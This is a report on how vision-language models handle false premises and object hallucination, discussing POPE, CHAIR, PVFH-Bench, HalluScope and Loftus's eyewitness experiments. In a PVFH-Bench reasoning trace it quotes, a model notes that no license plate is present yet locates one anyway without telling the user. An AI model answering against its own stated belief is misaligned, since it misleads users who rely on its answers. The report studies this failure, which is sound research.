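# How vision-language models handle false premises in images and in text

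## What a false premise about an image is

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to read charts, invoices, medical scans and screenshots, and most of their requests assume something, such as that the chart covers last year, that the scan shows a chest, or that the attachment went through. Sometimes the assumption is false. The model can then point out the mistake or answer as if the assumption were true, and the second kind of answer usually looks like any other. Since 2016, researchers have been measuring how well AI systems catch such mistakes. A newer question is whether it matters if the mistake is in the text, in the image, or in a mismatch between the two.

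A photograph shows a person on a bench with a folded newspaper on their lap. The user asks whether the magazine is mainly in the upper or lower half of the photograph, but there is no magazine. In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) put this question to Alibaba's model Qwen3.5-Plus, which answered that the magazine was mainly in the lower half.

### How the picture reaches the model

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. A vision-language model also converts the picture into vectors. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with three components. A vision encoder, which is a neural network trained on images, turns the picture into a grid of vectors, each describing a small region. A much smaller network, the merger, compresses every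 2×2 block of those vectors into one "visual token" with the same length as a word's vector. The language model then processes visual tokens and word tokens together. In the preceding generation, Qwen2.5-VL, the picture's vectors join the text's vectors in one sequence, and the language model treats both alike (Singh, He and Linzen, *A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

The commercial models also convert images into tokens. According to Anthropic's *Vision* documentation, each block of 28×28 pixels makes one visual token for its Claude models, so a 1000×1000-pixel image uses 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. OpenAI uses blocks of 32×32 pixels for GPT-6 Astra. A newspaper that fills a tenth of the Claude-sized image would take up about 130 tokens, while the question about it might be a dozen words long. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) note in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that Llama-3.2-11B-Vision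 instead keeps the image out of the token sequence and feeds it to the language model by a separate route.

In the Qwen design, the word "magazine" and the image patches of newsprint both reach the language model as vectors, and the answer depends on both. No separate component checks the word against the image. If the answer corrects the false premise, that is because training happened to produce that response.

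### Premises, false and unsupported

A premise is something a question takes for granted. When the premise comes from the question's wording, philosophers of language call it a presupposition. The classic account is in Peter Strawson's 1950 paper "On Referring". *Presupposition* (2011), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the definition that developed from that account, which is that one sentence presupposes another if the second is true whenever the first is either true or false.

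Cohen (2008), in *Strawson*, describes Strawson's disagreement with Bertrand Russell over the sentence "The king of France is bald". Russell held that the sentence entails that France has a king, so it is false if there is no king. Strawson held that the sentence presupposes a king. If there is no king, the speaker has not picked out anyone for "is bald" to be true or false of, so the sentence is neither true nor false.

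Presuppositions also survive when a statement becomes a question. "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, still presupposes that there is a knave. Similarly, both answers offered in the magazine question, upper half and lower half, presuppose a magazine. Russell would call both answers false and Strawson would call them neither true nor false, but on either view neither is true, so a correct reply has to say something other than the two options. "Is there a magazine in the picture?" is much easier in this respect, because the true answer, "no", is one of the options.

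"Premise" covers more than presupposition in this strict sense. A caption can state a falsehood outright, and a question can then rely on it. Anyone who asks a model what is wrong with an X-ray also assumes that the model received it.

A false premise is one that the image, the text or known fact contradicts. The magazine is a false premise if the photograph is sharp and complete. An unsupported premise is one that nothing in the input confirms. If the photograph is so blurred that the paper could be anything, or if the user forgot to attach it, the magazine is an unsupported premise, because there may well be one. Even a perfect photograph leaves many premises unsupported, such as claims about what is inside a closed bag or beyond the edge of the frame, which it can seldom refute.

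The two kinds call for different replies. "There is no magazine" is correct for the sharp photograph, but for the blurred one a model can justifiably say only that the picture does not settle the matter. *HaloQuest* (2024), a collection of images and questions designed to provoke errors, labels the two kinds "false premise" and "insufficient context". It asked annotators for questions about something related to the image that nobody could answer by looking at it, and sorted the questions into the two kinds afterwards.

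### Three senses of where the defect sits

It is common to speak of a defect "in the text" or "in the image". The phrase can mean three different things.

The location of a false premise can be defined in three ways. It can be the altered input, which the experimenters changed to create the defect, the needed evidence, which is the input or inputs a model must read to notice the defect, or the input a reader would consider wrong. In the magazine question, the altered input is the text, because the experimenters put the false word there. The needed evidence is the text and the image together, because the question is ordinary on its own. A reader would blame the text, because the user is asking about the photograph.

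Here are four small cases built from the same scene.

| Case | Altered input | Needed evidence | Input taken to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text calls the same paper a newspaper and, two sentences later, a magazine | Text | Text alone | The text, though not any particular sentence |
| A caption mentions a magazine; the photograph shows a newspaper | Text or image, depending on which one the experimenters changed | Text and image | Usually the caption |
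| Two photographs, supposedly of the same moment, show a newspaper and a magazine | One of the images | Both images, plus the claim that they show the same moment | Unclear |
| The user asks about "the photograph" and attaches none | Image (removed) | The text, plus the absence of any image | The missing attachment |

*MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle flawed inputs, with separate categories for intra-textual contradiction, cross-modal contradiction, inter-visual contradiction and missing images.

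The caption case shows how the senses of "false premise" differ. An experimenter can create the same kind of conflict by rewriting a true caption or by editing the photograph, and the model has no record of which one was changed. Knowing which input was altered also doesn't settle which one is at fault. In a newspaper archive one would suspect the caption, but when a user has uploaded the wrong file, the caption is correct and the photograph is wrong.

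Two photographs contradict each other only if something, normally a sentence, asserts that they show the same moment, so even this contradiction usually depends on text. Otherwise, the person on the bench may have put down the newspaper and picked up a magazine between the two pictures. In the case of the missing photograph, the premise that the conversation contains a photograph is false, and the premise that the photograph shows a magazine is unsupported.

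From here on, this report labels each experiment by its altered input and its needed evidence, which are both facts about the experiment's design. It doesn't use blame as a label, because blame depends on context and sometimes has no answer. Both labels are necessary because a study can hold one fixed while the other varies. Suppose a model catches the self-contradictory text but misses the rewritten caption. The two cases differ in the needed evidence, but the experimenters altered only text in both, so it would be wrong to report that the model is worse at "image defects".

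### What a model can do, and how to score it

A model can respond to the magazine question in roughly five ways. It can accept the premise and place the magazine in the lower half. It can correct the premise without mentioning the error, answering "The newspaper is in the lower half." It can point out that the image shows a newspaper and no magazine. It can reply with a question, such as "Do you mean the newspaper?" Or it can decline to answer.

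People accept most presuppositions without comment, adjusting what they take to be true to fit what the speaker has assumed. Linguists call this accommodation. Conversation would be slow without it, but it is a mistake when the hearer has contrary evidence in front of them.

Tests differ on whether silent correction counts as detecting a false premise. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), which tests false premises in longer conversations, counts a response as detection if it clearly uses the right premise. Li and colleagues require an explicit statement that something is wrong with the input, so they score silent correction as a miss. "The newspaper is in the lower half" therefore passes under the first rule but fails under the second. Both rules have some merit, because the reply shows that the model did not accept the false premise, but a user who really believed the image showed a magazine may think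 the model merely used another word for it.

Mixed replies are also hard to grade. Wang and colleagues found that one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, often said the object was absent but then gave either the position of a visible substitute or the position the object would have had. When they had a different AI model grade the same answers, Seed-2.0-Lite's score on questions like the magazine one fell from 68.6 to 54.3 percent.

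A larger problem is that a detection rate means little by itself. A program that answered every question with "your question rests on a mistake" would detect every false premise. Experimenters must therefore also ask sound questions and count the false alarms, where a model reports a defect in an input that has none. Li and colleagues compute their detection rate over flawed inputs only, so a model could score well either by reading carefully or by objecting to everything. The *FPCO-Dialog* rule also covers sound questions and flags needless corrections.

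*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a study of a language model that runs on the user's own device, shows why it is useful to also measure refusals on answerable questions. The model held back on only 30.9 percent of 110 questions with a false premise, and it refused just one of 150 answerable control questions (0.7 percent). It seldom refused, but nearly all its refusals were on false-premise questions, so the little caution it showed barely reduced its helpfulness. Training a model to be more cautious can make it refuse answerable questions too. Ahmed and colleagues taught models to decline when the image was blank or wrong. Four training runs of one model, differing only in their random seed, then declined between 3.5 and 25 percent of questions whose image was good.

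How much a false alarm rate hurts depends on how common flawed questions are. Let *p* be the share of questions that are flawed, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The share of a model's objections that are justified is then

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When flawed questions are rare, *p* is small, and even a modest false-alarm rate *f* produces more false alarms than true detections. This problem tends not to show up in test sets, because their makers include a large share of flawed questions.

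### The 2016 study of question relevance

*Question Relevance in VQA* (Ray, Christie and colleagues, 2016) is, by its own account, the first study of the problem. It deals with visual question answering, the task of answering a question about a picture. Systems at the time chose their answer from a fixed set and always gave one. In the paper's example, a system asked for the capital of Argentina replies "fire hydrant".

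The researchers separated questions that need no image, like the one about Argentina, from visual questions whose premise is false for the image, such as "What is the girl wearing?" when the image contains no girl. To collect the second kind, they paired images with random questions, asked three crowd workers per pair whether the question applied, and took the majority answer. This gave 10,793 pairs on 1,500 images, and 79 percent of the pairs had a false premise.

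They then trained separate classifiers to tell the sound pairs from the false ones. Some used the answering system's uncertainty, on the theory that an inapplicable question would make the system spread probability over many answers. The raw measure of uncertainty reached only 59.7 percent accuracy, averaged over the two classes so that guessing scores 50, and a classifier that used the whole spread of answers reached only 64.2 percent. Classifiers that compared text with text did better. A captioning model wrote a caption for the image, or a question that would suit it, and a small network scored how well the user's question matched that text. Both versions reached about 74.5 percent.

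The version that compared questions with questions detected 74.9 percent of false premises and wrongly flagged about 26 percent of sound questions. Because four in five test questions had a false premise, roughly 92 percent of its flags were correct. If users got the premise wrong only one time in twenty, the formula above implies that about 13 percent of its flags would be correct.

Human judges nevertheless preferred the system with the relevance check. When they compared replies to 120 questions, they chose that system 65.8 percent of the time and the one that always answered 1.6 percent of the time. About 82 percent of the questions were irrelevant to their image, which favors a system that objects often. But the judges often preferred the system with the check even when it refused a legitimate question and the other system answered that question wrongly.

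Little of this carries over to a modern vision-language model. The detector was a separate program, trained for one job and run on every question, so its accuracy doesn't show whether a model answering a question will object unprompted. Random pairing also produces gross mismatches, such as a question about a woman's clothes paired with a picture of a cat, and a one-line caption is enough to expose most of them. A subtler mismatch, such as a magazine described as a newspaper, would require a closer look at the image. The study also couldn't compare defects in the text with defects in the image, because the researchers changed only which question went with which picture, and detecting a mismatch always required both.

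The classifiers also labelled a whole question as false without identifying which premise failed. Ray and colleagues left identifying the premise for future work, and suggested that a better system would reply "There is no woman" when asked what the woman is wearing in the picture of the cat. A current vision-language model can produce that sentence without an added classifier because it writes free text.

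## Asking whether an object is in the picture

The most direct way to test whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image is to ask it about them. A question such as "Is there a dog in the image?" has one right answer, and a program can grade the reply. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known set of such questions, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). POPE measures object hallucination, which is saying that an object is in an image when it is not.

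### The caption score that POPE replaced

Earlier work looked for hallucinated objects in captions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined a score called CHAIR, which has two versions:

CHAIR<sub>i</sub> = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR<sub>s</sub> = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

The pictures come from COCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators have marked 80 kinds of object. A program reads each caption and maps synonyms to the 80 names, so "player" counts as a person, but it does not count a hot dog as a dog. An object counts as present if the annotators marked it or a human-written caption mentions it.

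One captioning system of the time produced "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a picture without a bench. One of the three objects it mentioned was absent, so the caption's CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 0.33. On a standard score that compares captions with human ones, this caption got 0.87, while a caption of the same picture that didn't mention a bench got only 0.54. Across the systems tested, between 7.4 and 17.7 percent of captions contained a hallucinated object. The systems that hallucinated more also tended to make the mistakes a text-only word predictor would make, such as adding a fork to a plate of broccoli. Such mistakes reflect a language prior, which is a tendency to give the answer that the words suggest without the image.

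CHAIR scores depend heavily on how the experimenter asks for the caption. Li and colleagues gave the model LLaVA two instructions that mean nearly the same thing, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". With the second, captions were about 40 percent longer, and the share with a hallucinated object rose from 32.7 to 62.7 percent. The ranking of LLaVA and another model, MultiModal-GPT, on CHAIR<sub>i</sub> also reversed. A longer caption gives a model more chances to mention an object that isn't there, and the model with the lowest rates, InstructBLIP, wrote the shortest captions.

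### How POPE chooses absent objects

POPE uses 500 COCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. There are three ways of choosing the absent ones:

- **Random:** any of the 80 kinds that the photograph lacks.
- **Popular:** the three most common kinds in the whole collection that the photograph lacks.
- **Adversarial:** the three missing kinds that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph.

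For a picture of a laptop on a desk, the random version might include a question about a giraffe, and the adversarial version one about a keyboard. Each of the three versions has 3,000 questions, including the same 1,500 about objects that are present. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses a larger edition, with 27,000 questions about images from three collections.

The popular and adversarial versions follow from what Li and colleagues found in captions. In four models, 42 to 55 percent of hallucinated objects were among the ten most common kinds in COCO. In pictures with a dining table, 56 to 66 percent of hallucinated objects were among the ten kinds that most often appear with one. Developers had built much of these models' training data from COCO, so the models had probably learned which objects usually appear together.

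### Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and the share of yeses

An answer to a POPE question can be a correct yes, a false yes, a correct no or a miss, which is a "no" about an object that is in the picture. Suppose model A answers 500 questions about present objects and 500 about absent ones. It gives 480 correct yeses and 100 false ones, which leaves 20 misses and 400 correct noes. Model B answers yes less often on the same questions, with 400 correct yeses and 20 false ones.

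| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers / all questions | 880/1,000 = 0.88 | 880/1,000 = 0.88 |
| Precision | Correct yeses / all yeses | 480/580 = 0.83 | 400/420 = 0.95 |
| Recall | Correct yeses / present objects | 480/500 = 0.96 | 400/500 = 0.80 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Yes share | All yeses / all questions | 580/1,000 = 0.58 | 420/1,000 = 0.42 |

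Model A hallucinated one in five absent objects and model B one in twenty-five, but their accuracy was identical. Real models differ in the same way. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) ran 17 open models on POPE, including two sizes of InternVL2.5. The 26-billion-parameter model was 89.5 percent accurate and the 78-billion-parameter model 89.4 percent. Averaged over the three versions of the test, the smaller model wrongly answered yes for 14.4 percent of absent objects and the larger one for 4.3 percent.

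F1, POPE's main score, doesn't fix this. Its formula leaves out correct noes, which are the answers that avoid a hallucination. On a balanced test, a program that always prints "yes" has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, while one that always prints "no" has the same accuracy but an F1 of zero. The true negative rate, which is the share of absent objects that the model correctly denied, is therefore more useful for measuring hallucination. It is 0.80 for model A and 0.96 for model B.

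### The 2023 results and the bias towards yes

Li and colleagues tested five models, all from 2023. The figures below are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, popular | Accuracy, adversarial | Yes share, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.3 | 50.6 | 50.7 | 98.7 |
| LLaVA | 54.4 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 99.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8 | 68.3 | 66.6 | 66.7 |
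| InstructBLIP | 88.7 | 81.4 | 74.4 | 69.0 |

On the adversarial questions, MultiModal-GPT scored exactly the same as a program that always answers "yes", and two other models scored close to that. InstructBLIP's recall hardly changed between versions of the test, but its accuracy fell because it said yes more often to absent objects that fitted the scene.

Li and colleagues also argued that POPE is more stable than CHAIR, because LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 across four wordings of the question. This is weak evidence, since a model that nearly always answers yes will score about 66.7 however the question is worded. A better argument for POPE is that its answers agree with the models' captions. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects and its captions mentioned none of them, while MiniGPT-4 answered no for 1,445 and its captions mentioned five.

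Yes-bias is the tendency to answer yes regardless of the question. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, measure it as the share of questions a model answers yes minus the share whose true answer is yes. This equals false yeses minus misses, divided by the number of questions, so it is +0.08 for model A and −0.08 for model B. They tested LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, on nearly identical pairs of questions with opposite answers. On three of the six test sets, it answered yes more than 90 percent of the time, although only about half of the true answers were yes. *VaPR* (2025) reports the same bias in versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL.

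At least in this model, the bias toward answering yes came partly from giving too little weight to the question. Chan and colleagues changed the model's attention weights, which set how much it draws on each token as it computes its answer. Much of the weight goes to tokens before the image, such as a start marker and standing instructions. When they moved that weight to the image and the question in the last eight of the 32 layers, the share of yes answers fell on all six test sets, and accuracy improved on five. Moving it to the question alone generally helped more than moving it to the image alone.

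### Where the scores stand

Scores have risen a lot since 2023, but they vary with the set-up. The 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein ran in April 2025 had average F1 scores between 85.7 and 90.1 percent. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, report accuracies between 94 and 98 percent for seven open models, including three sizes of Qwen3-VL. *DEEPO* (2026), a paper about a training method, reports 86.9 for GPT-4o and 81.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Scores for the same model also differ between papers. LLaVA-1.5 scores 94 percent in Lan and colleagues' paper but 85.2 percent in *From Pixels to Tokens* by Shang, Yang and colleagues (2024), who used adversarial questions. A difference of two or three points between papers is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

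The labels are a second problem. Neuhaus and Hein rechecked all 500 photographs, with two people agreeing on each label. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3 percent were wrong and 13.8 percent were ambiguous. COCO's annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli and a kite carried over a shoulder as an umbrella. Of the official "no" answers, 1.7 percent were wrong, often because someone had overlooked a small or half-hidden object, and 4.3 percent were ambiguous. For example, COCO's annotators had not been consistent about whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

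Wrong labels make up about 5.5 percent of the test, so a model that answered every question correctly would score at most about 94.5 percent on the original labels, averaged over the three versions. To score higher, a model would have to reproduce some of the annotators' mistakes.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and graded the 17 models again. These are some of the average results, in percent, with each model's rank in brackets.

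| Model | Yes share, original labels | F1, original labels | F1, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0 | 90.1 (1st) | 91.3 (10th) |
| Ovis2-8B | 45.5 | 90.0 (2nd) | 94.1 (3rd) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0 | 89.9 (3rd) | 94.2 (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8 | 89.7 (4th) | 91.1 (12th) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7 | 88.7 (12th) | 94.1 (2nd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2 | 87.4 (14th) | 92.9 (4th) |

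The models that fell were the ones that said yes more readily. About 140 questions asked about an absent object but had yes as the official answer, so the original labels counted a hallucination as correct. On the random version, correcting the labels raised InternVL2.5-26B's count of false yes answers from 60 to 111. Five of the 17 models said yes too often on average under the original labels, compared with eleven under the corrected ones.

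Label errors also account for many of the apparent mistakes in newer work. *SpecLook* (2026), a paper on making image-inspecting models faster, checked 234 supposedly wrong answers against the corrected labels. The model had been right in 137 cases, and another 41 questions were ambiguous, which leaves 56 real errors, about a quarter of the total.

### Harder absent objects

Even with corrected labels, the test is no longer hard for many of the 17 models, which get more than 90 percent of both present and absent objects right. These scores don't show that object hallucination is nearly solved, because POPE covers only 80 kinds of object in ordinary photographs, and harder cases are easy to find.

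In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched a collection of billions of web images for pictures in which a model reports an object that an object detector does not find. They found more than 950,000 such pictures across 380 kinds of object and three models. For instance, PaliGemma reported a ptarmigan in pictures of bare mountainsides, where ptarmigans live.

DASH-B, a smaller test built from these pictures, has 1,341 images that also led two further models to report absent objects and that two people checked. On average, three open models correctly answered that an object was absent in 96.0 percent of cases on POPE, but in only 48.6 percent on DASH-B. GPT-4o-mini reached 76.7 percent on DASH-B. Because the DASH-B images were chosen for having produced wrong answers from other models, these results don't measure error rates in everyday use. They do show that a model with a good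 POPE score can still hallucinate objects.

Newer models don't clearly do better on other tests. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (August 2026) gives object-existence hallucination rates of 14.0 percent for GPT-5 and 22.0 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 9.5 percent for the much smaller and older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. As of May 2026, researchers had not settled on one measure. They usually report both CHAIR and POPE, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026).

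### What a POPE score measures

To answer a POPE question, a model needs a rough idea of the scene more than a close look at the object. When Lan and colleagues deleted three quarters of the visual tokens at random, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell by only about 3 points. The remaining tokens may carry information about more than a quarter of the picture, because the vision encoder has already mixed information between regions. But seven models still scored between 76 and 81 percent with three quarters of the photograph painted black before encoding. With no image, they scored between 50 and 57 percent, so they do use the picture.

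They also used an image generator to replace the object the question asked about with an unrelated one. The question stayed the same, so the right answer became "no". Six models still said yes in 27 to 63 percent of cases, with the newer Qwen3-VL models at the lower end and LLaVA-1.5 at the top. The rest of the scene still suggested the missing object.

Vision-language models sometimes answer wrongly because the rest of the model fails to use information that the vision encoder has captured. Shang and colleagues attached an object detector to the vision encoder of MiniGPT-v2 and compared the detector's results with the model's answers to 3,000 POPE questions. The detector was right on 308 of the 499 questions that the model got wrong. Adding the detected objects to the prompt as text raised the model's accuracy from 83.3 to 88.8 percent.

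POPE uses normal photographs and varies only the object named in the question. The model needs both the text and the image to answer. A question like "Is there a magazine in the picture?" contains no false premise, and it names the object to check for. A POPE score reflects how well a model recognizes objects and how strongly it tends to answer yes. It doesn't show whether the model would object if a user assumed that an absent object was there.

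Wang and colleagues, whose magazine question opened this report, also asked models directly whether an object was in the picture. In 258 COCO photographs, they paired a visible object with an absent one that looks similar, such as a newspaper with a magazine. They tested ten models, five of them also in a reasoning mode. Average accuracy was 97.4 percent when they asked whether the visible object was there and 77.8 percent when they asked about the absent one. It fell to 43.5 percent when the question presupposed that the absent object was there.

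## Leading questions about an object that is not there

Many models that correctly answer that an image contains no magazine will still give a location for it when a question assumes it is there. Psychologists found a similar effect of wording in people half a century ago, and Wang and colleagues cite one of them, Elizabeth Loftus, as the inspiration for their test.

### Loftus's eyewitness experiments

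*Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) describes four experiments with 490 participants. Loftus showed students a short film, gave them a questionnaire immediately afterwards, and later asked what they had seen.

In the best-known experiment, Loftus showed 150 students a film of a car accident. The film contained no barn, but she asked half of the students to estimate how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn while traveling along the country road". The other half got the same question without the barn. A week later, Loftus asked all of them whether they had seen a barn. Of the students whose question had mentioned it, 13 (17.3 percent) said yes, compared with 2 (2.7 percent) of the others.

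To test whether merely reading the word "barn" was enough, Loftus showed another 150 students a film shot from inside a car that hits a baby carriage. All of them answered 40 filler questions. Fifty also answered five open questions about things the film did not show, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" Another fifty answered five questions that presupposed the same things, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A week later, all three groups answered the open questions. Students who had been asked the presupposing questions said yes 29.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.6 percent for those who had been asked the open questions and 8.4 percent for the rest. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant, so presupposing an object had more effect than mentioning it.

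The effect extended to numbers. Forty students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class. Half then read the question "Was the leader of the twelve demonstrators who entered the classroom a male?", and the other half read the same question with "four" instead of "twelve". When Loftus asked a week later how many demonstrators there had been, the "twelve" group answered 8.85 on average and the "four" group 6.40.

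The comparison with vision-language models is loose. Loftus was studying memory, and she wrote that she was concerned with the answers to later questions rather than the answer to the leading question itself. Her students could not watch the film again, whereas a model has the whole image in its input while it writes. Her explanation, that people build the false detail into their memory of the event, therefore doesn't apply to a model answering a single question. An earlier study that she summarizes is a somewhat closer parallel, although its students were also answering from memory. In that study, 100 students answered questions immediately after a film. Those who read "Did you see the broken headlight?" were more likely to report seeing the item than those who read "a broken headlight", whether or not the film had shown it.

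The experimental design does carry over. One group gets an open question about an absent object, and another gets a question that presupposes the object is there.

### The four questions in PVFH-Bench

Wang and colleagues published PVFH-Bench in October 2026 (PVFH stands for "premise-induced visual fixation hallucination"). They used Qwen3.5-Plus to pick a visible object and an absent look-alike for each of 258 photographs, then wrote four questions per photograph, 1,032 in total. The accuracies below are percentages.

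| Type of question | Example | Correct reply | Mean of all 15 rows | Mean of 10 models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, visible object | Is the newspaper in the image? | Yes | 97.4 | 97.2 |
| Open, look-alike | Is the magazine in the image? | No | 77.8 | 76.0 |
| Presupposing, ordinary absent object | Is the television mainly in the upper half or the lower half? | There is no television | 72.8 | 71.9 |
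| Presupposing, look-alike | Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half? | There is no magazine | 43.5 | 45.2 |

The published means average fifteen rows of results. Five models count twice because each has one row for direct answers and one for a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The comparisons below use only the ten direct rows, which changes the averages by less than two points.

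All four questions use the same photograph, and only the text changes. A model always requires both the text and the image to detect the problem.

Asking openly about the magazine instead of the newspaper lowers accuracy by 21 points. The drop mostly measures whether the model can tell the two objects apart, but the correct answer also changes from yes to no, so a bias toward answering yes would lower accuracy by itself.

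Accuracy falls by a further 31 points when an open question about the magazine is replaced with one that presupposes the magazine is there. The absent object is the same in both questions, so poor recognition can't explain the drop unless the new wording makes recognition worse. This is the comparison that resembles Loftus's school bus experiment.

Scores fall by 27 points when the questions presuppose the magazine instead of the television. A false premise is therefore much more effective at misleading a model when something in the picture could pass for the missing object. The test also included fewer kinds of ordinary absent object (36) than of look-alike (160).

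The design has no open question about the television, so it can't measure how much presupposition hurts performance when nothing in the photograph resembles the object.

On the presupposing look-alike questions, Qwen3.5-Plus scored 74.8 percent, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, scored 1.9 percent. Gemma-3-4B was also wrong about four in five ordinary absent objects. Larger models did not reliably do better, since the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL both scored 58.1 percent. Qwen3.5-Plus had an advantage because it had chosen the object pairs and so had already named the visible object in every photograph. The only closed models in the test came from Alibaba and ByteDance, so the results don't show how closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would do.

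### Checks on the labels and the grading

An AI model, Qwen3.5-Flash, graded all the answers. One human annotator checked a sample of 200 and agreed with 191 of the grades, including 46 of the 50 on presupposing look-alike questions. The annotator also confirmed 41 of 43 objects labeled visible and 113 of 114 labeled absent. The audit was small, but an error rate of that size could not produce a 31-point drop.

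Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini regrade the ten models that answered directly. It was stricter, and lowered the average on presupposing look-alike questions from 45.2 to 42.4 percent. Under its grading, the gap between ordinary objects and look-alikes was 28.0 points. The researchers compare this with their original figure of 29.25, but that figure includes the reasoning modes, which GPT-5.4-mini did not regrade. On the same ten models, the first judge's gap was 26.75 points, so the second judge found a slightly larger effect.

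The grading rule may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. A reply passes if it states that the object is absent, rejects the premise or declines to choose, so a reply that corrects the premise without saying so would probably fail.

### Reasoning made the errors more common

Turning on reasoning lowered accuracy on questions that presupposed the look-alike in all five models with a reasoning mode, from an average of 60.9 to 40.2 percent. Qwen3.5-Plus fell furthest, from 74.8 to 36.8 percent. On questions that presupposed an ordinary absent object, the average fell from 84.7 to 74.4 percent, but on open questions about the look-alike it rose slightly, from 79.3 to 81.2 percent. Extra reasoning therefore made the models worse at objecting when a question assumed the magazine was there, but not at judging whether it was there. ByteDance's two Seed models let users set the amount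 of reasoning, and their accuracy did not improve steadily as the setting increased from minimal to high.

More than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors on presupposing look-alike questions were on photographs where the same model had answered the open question correctly. The averages alone imply a similar share. The five models got 18.8 percent of the open look-alike questions wrong and 59.8 percent of the presupposing ones. Even if every photograph that caused an error on the open question also caused one on the presupposing question, at least about 69 percent of the presupposing errors would be on photographs where the model had correctly denied the object.

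Two of Qwen3.5-Plus's reasoning traces show how this can happen. In the magazine case, the model described a folded paper that "looks like a newspaper or a large magazine". It then wrote "magazine/newspaper", located the paper on the person's lap, and answered that the magazine was in the lower half. Its reasoning included both possibilities but never settled which was right, and its answer used only the user's word, "magazine".

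In the other case, the user asked whether the license plate was to the left or right of the street sign. The photograph had no license plate, and the model wrote in its reasoning, "I'm confident there is no license plate". Its next sentence was "But I have to answer the question." It considered whether the user had mistaken a nearby "For Rent" or "Chapman Court" sign for a plate, then answered that the license plate was to the right, without saying that there was no plate. A later section discusses cases like this, where the answer omits a correction made in the reasoning.

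These two examples were hand-picked. To see which pattern was more common, the researchers had an AI model classify the errors on photographs where the reasoning model had denied the look-alike when asked openly. In most of these errors, as in the magazine case, the model used the visible object as evidence for the absent one.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much attention weight fell on the visible object's region in 50 pairs of responses, each to an open and a presupposing question about the same photograph. While the model was writing its final answer, the average weight per token was 17.4 percent higher for the presupposing question. They take this as a sign that the model stays fixed on the newspaper. The evidence is weak, because the medians were nearly identical, at 0.0025 and 0.0024, and the standard deviations were larger than the averages. Five of the eight question templates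 also name the visible object, as in "Is the magazine above or below the newspaper?", which gives the model an ordinary reason to attend to it. A model that was about to point out the mistake would also need to attend to the newspaper.

### Is the forced choice to blame?

"I have to answer the question" suggests an objection to the whole test. A model trained to follow instructions may treat "upper half or lower half" as an instruction to pick one, and do so without believing the premise. The two versions of the magazine question differ in the available answers as well as in the presupposition, because only the open question allows the correct answer, "no".

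The two-option format evidently doesn't prevent a model from rejecting the premise. The television questions in PVFH-Bench use the same two-option templates, and the models rejected the premise in 72 percent of them. Qwen3.5-Plus did so in 93.8 percent.

Questions that offer no options give better evidence. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) built a test called HalluScope from COCO photographs. They asked openly about an object that would fit the scene but was absent, such as a baseball cap at a baseball game, and then asked a question that presupposed it, such as what logo was on the batter's cap. The table gives the percentage of correct replies for the part of the test that uses COCO's own object labels.

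| Model | Open question | Presupposing question | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.5 | 64.8 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86.8 | 59.3 | 27.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.9 | 41.6 | 23.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 61.2 | 29.1 | 32.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.6 | 6.3 | 48.3 |

The average drop is 29.6 points, close to the 31 points in PVFH-Bench, although the models and the kind of absent object are different. When asked openly about unrelated objects, such as a statue at the baseball game, the same five models correctly denied them 93 percent of the time on average. PVFH-Bench has no comparable figure, and this one suggests that presupposing even an ordinary absent object lowers accuracy by about 20 points.

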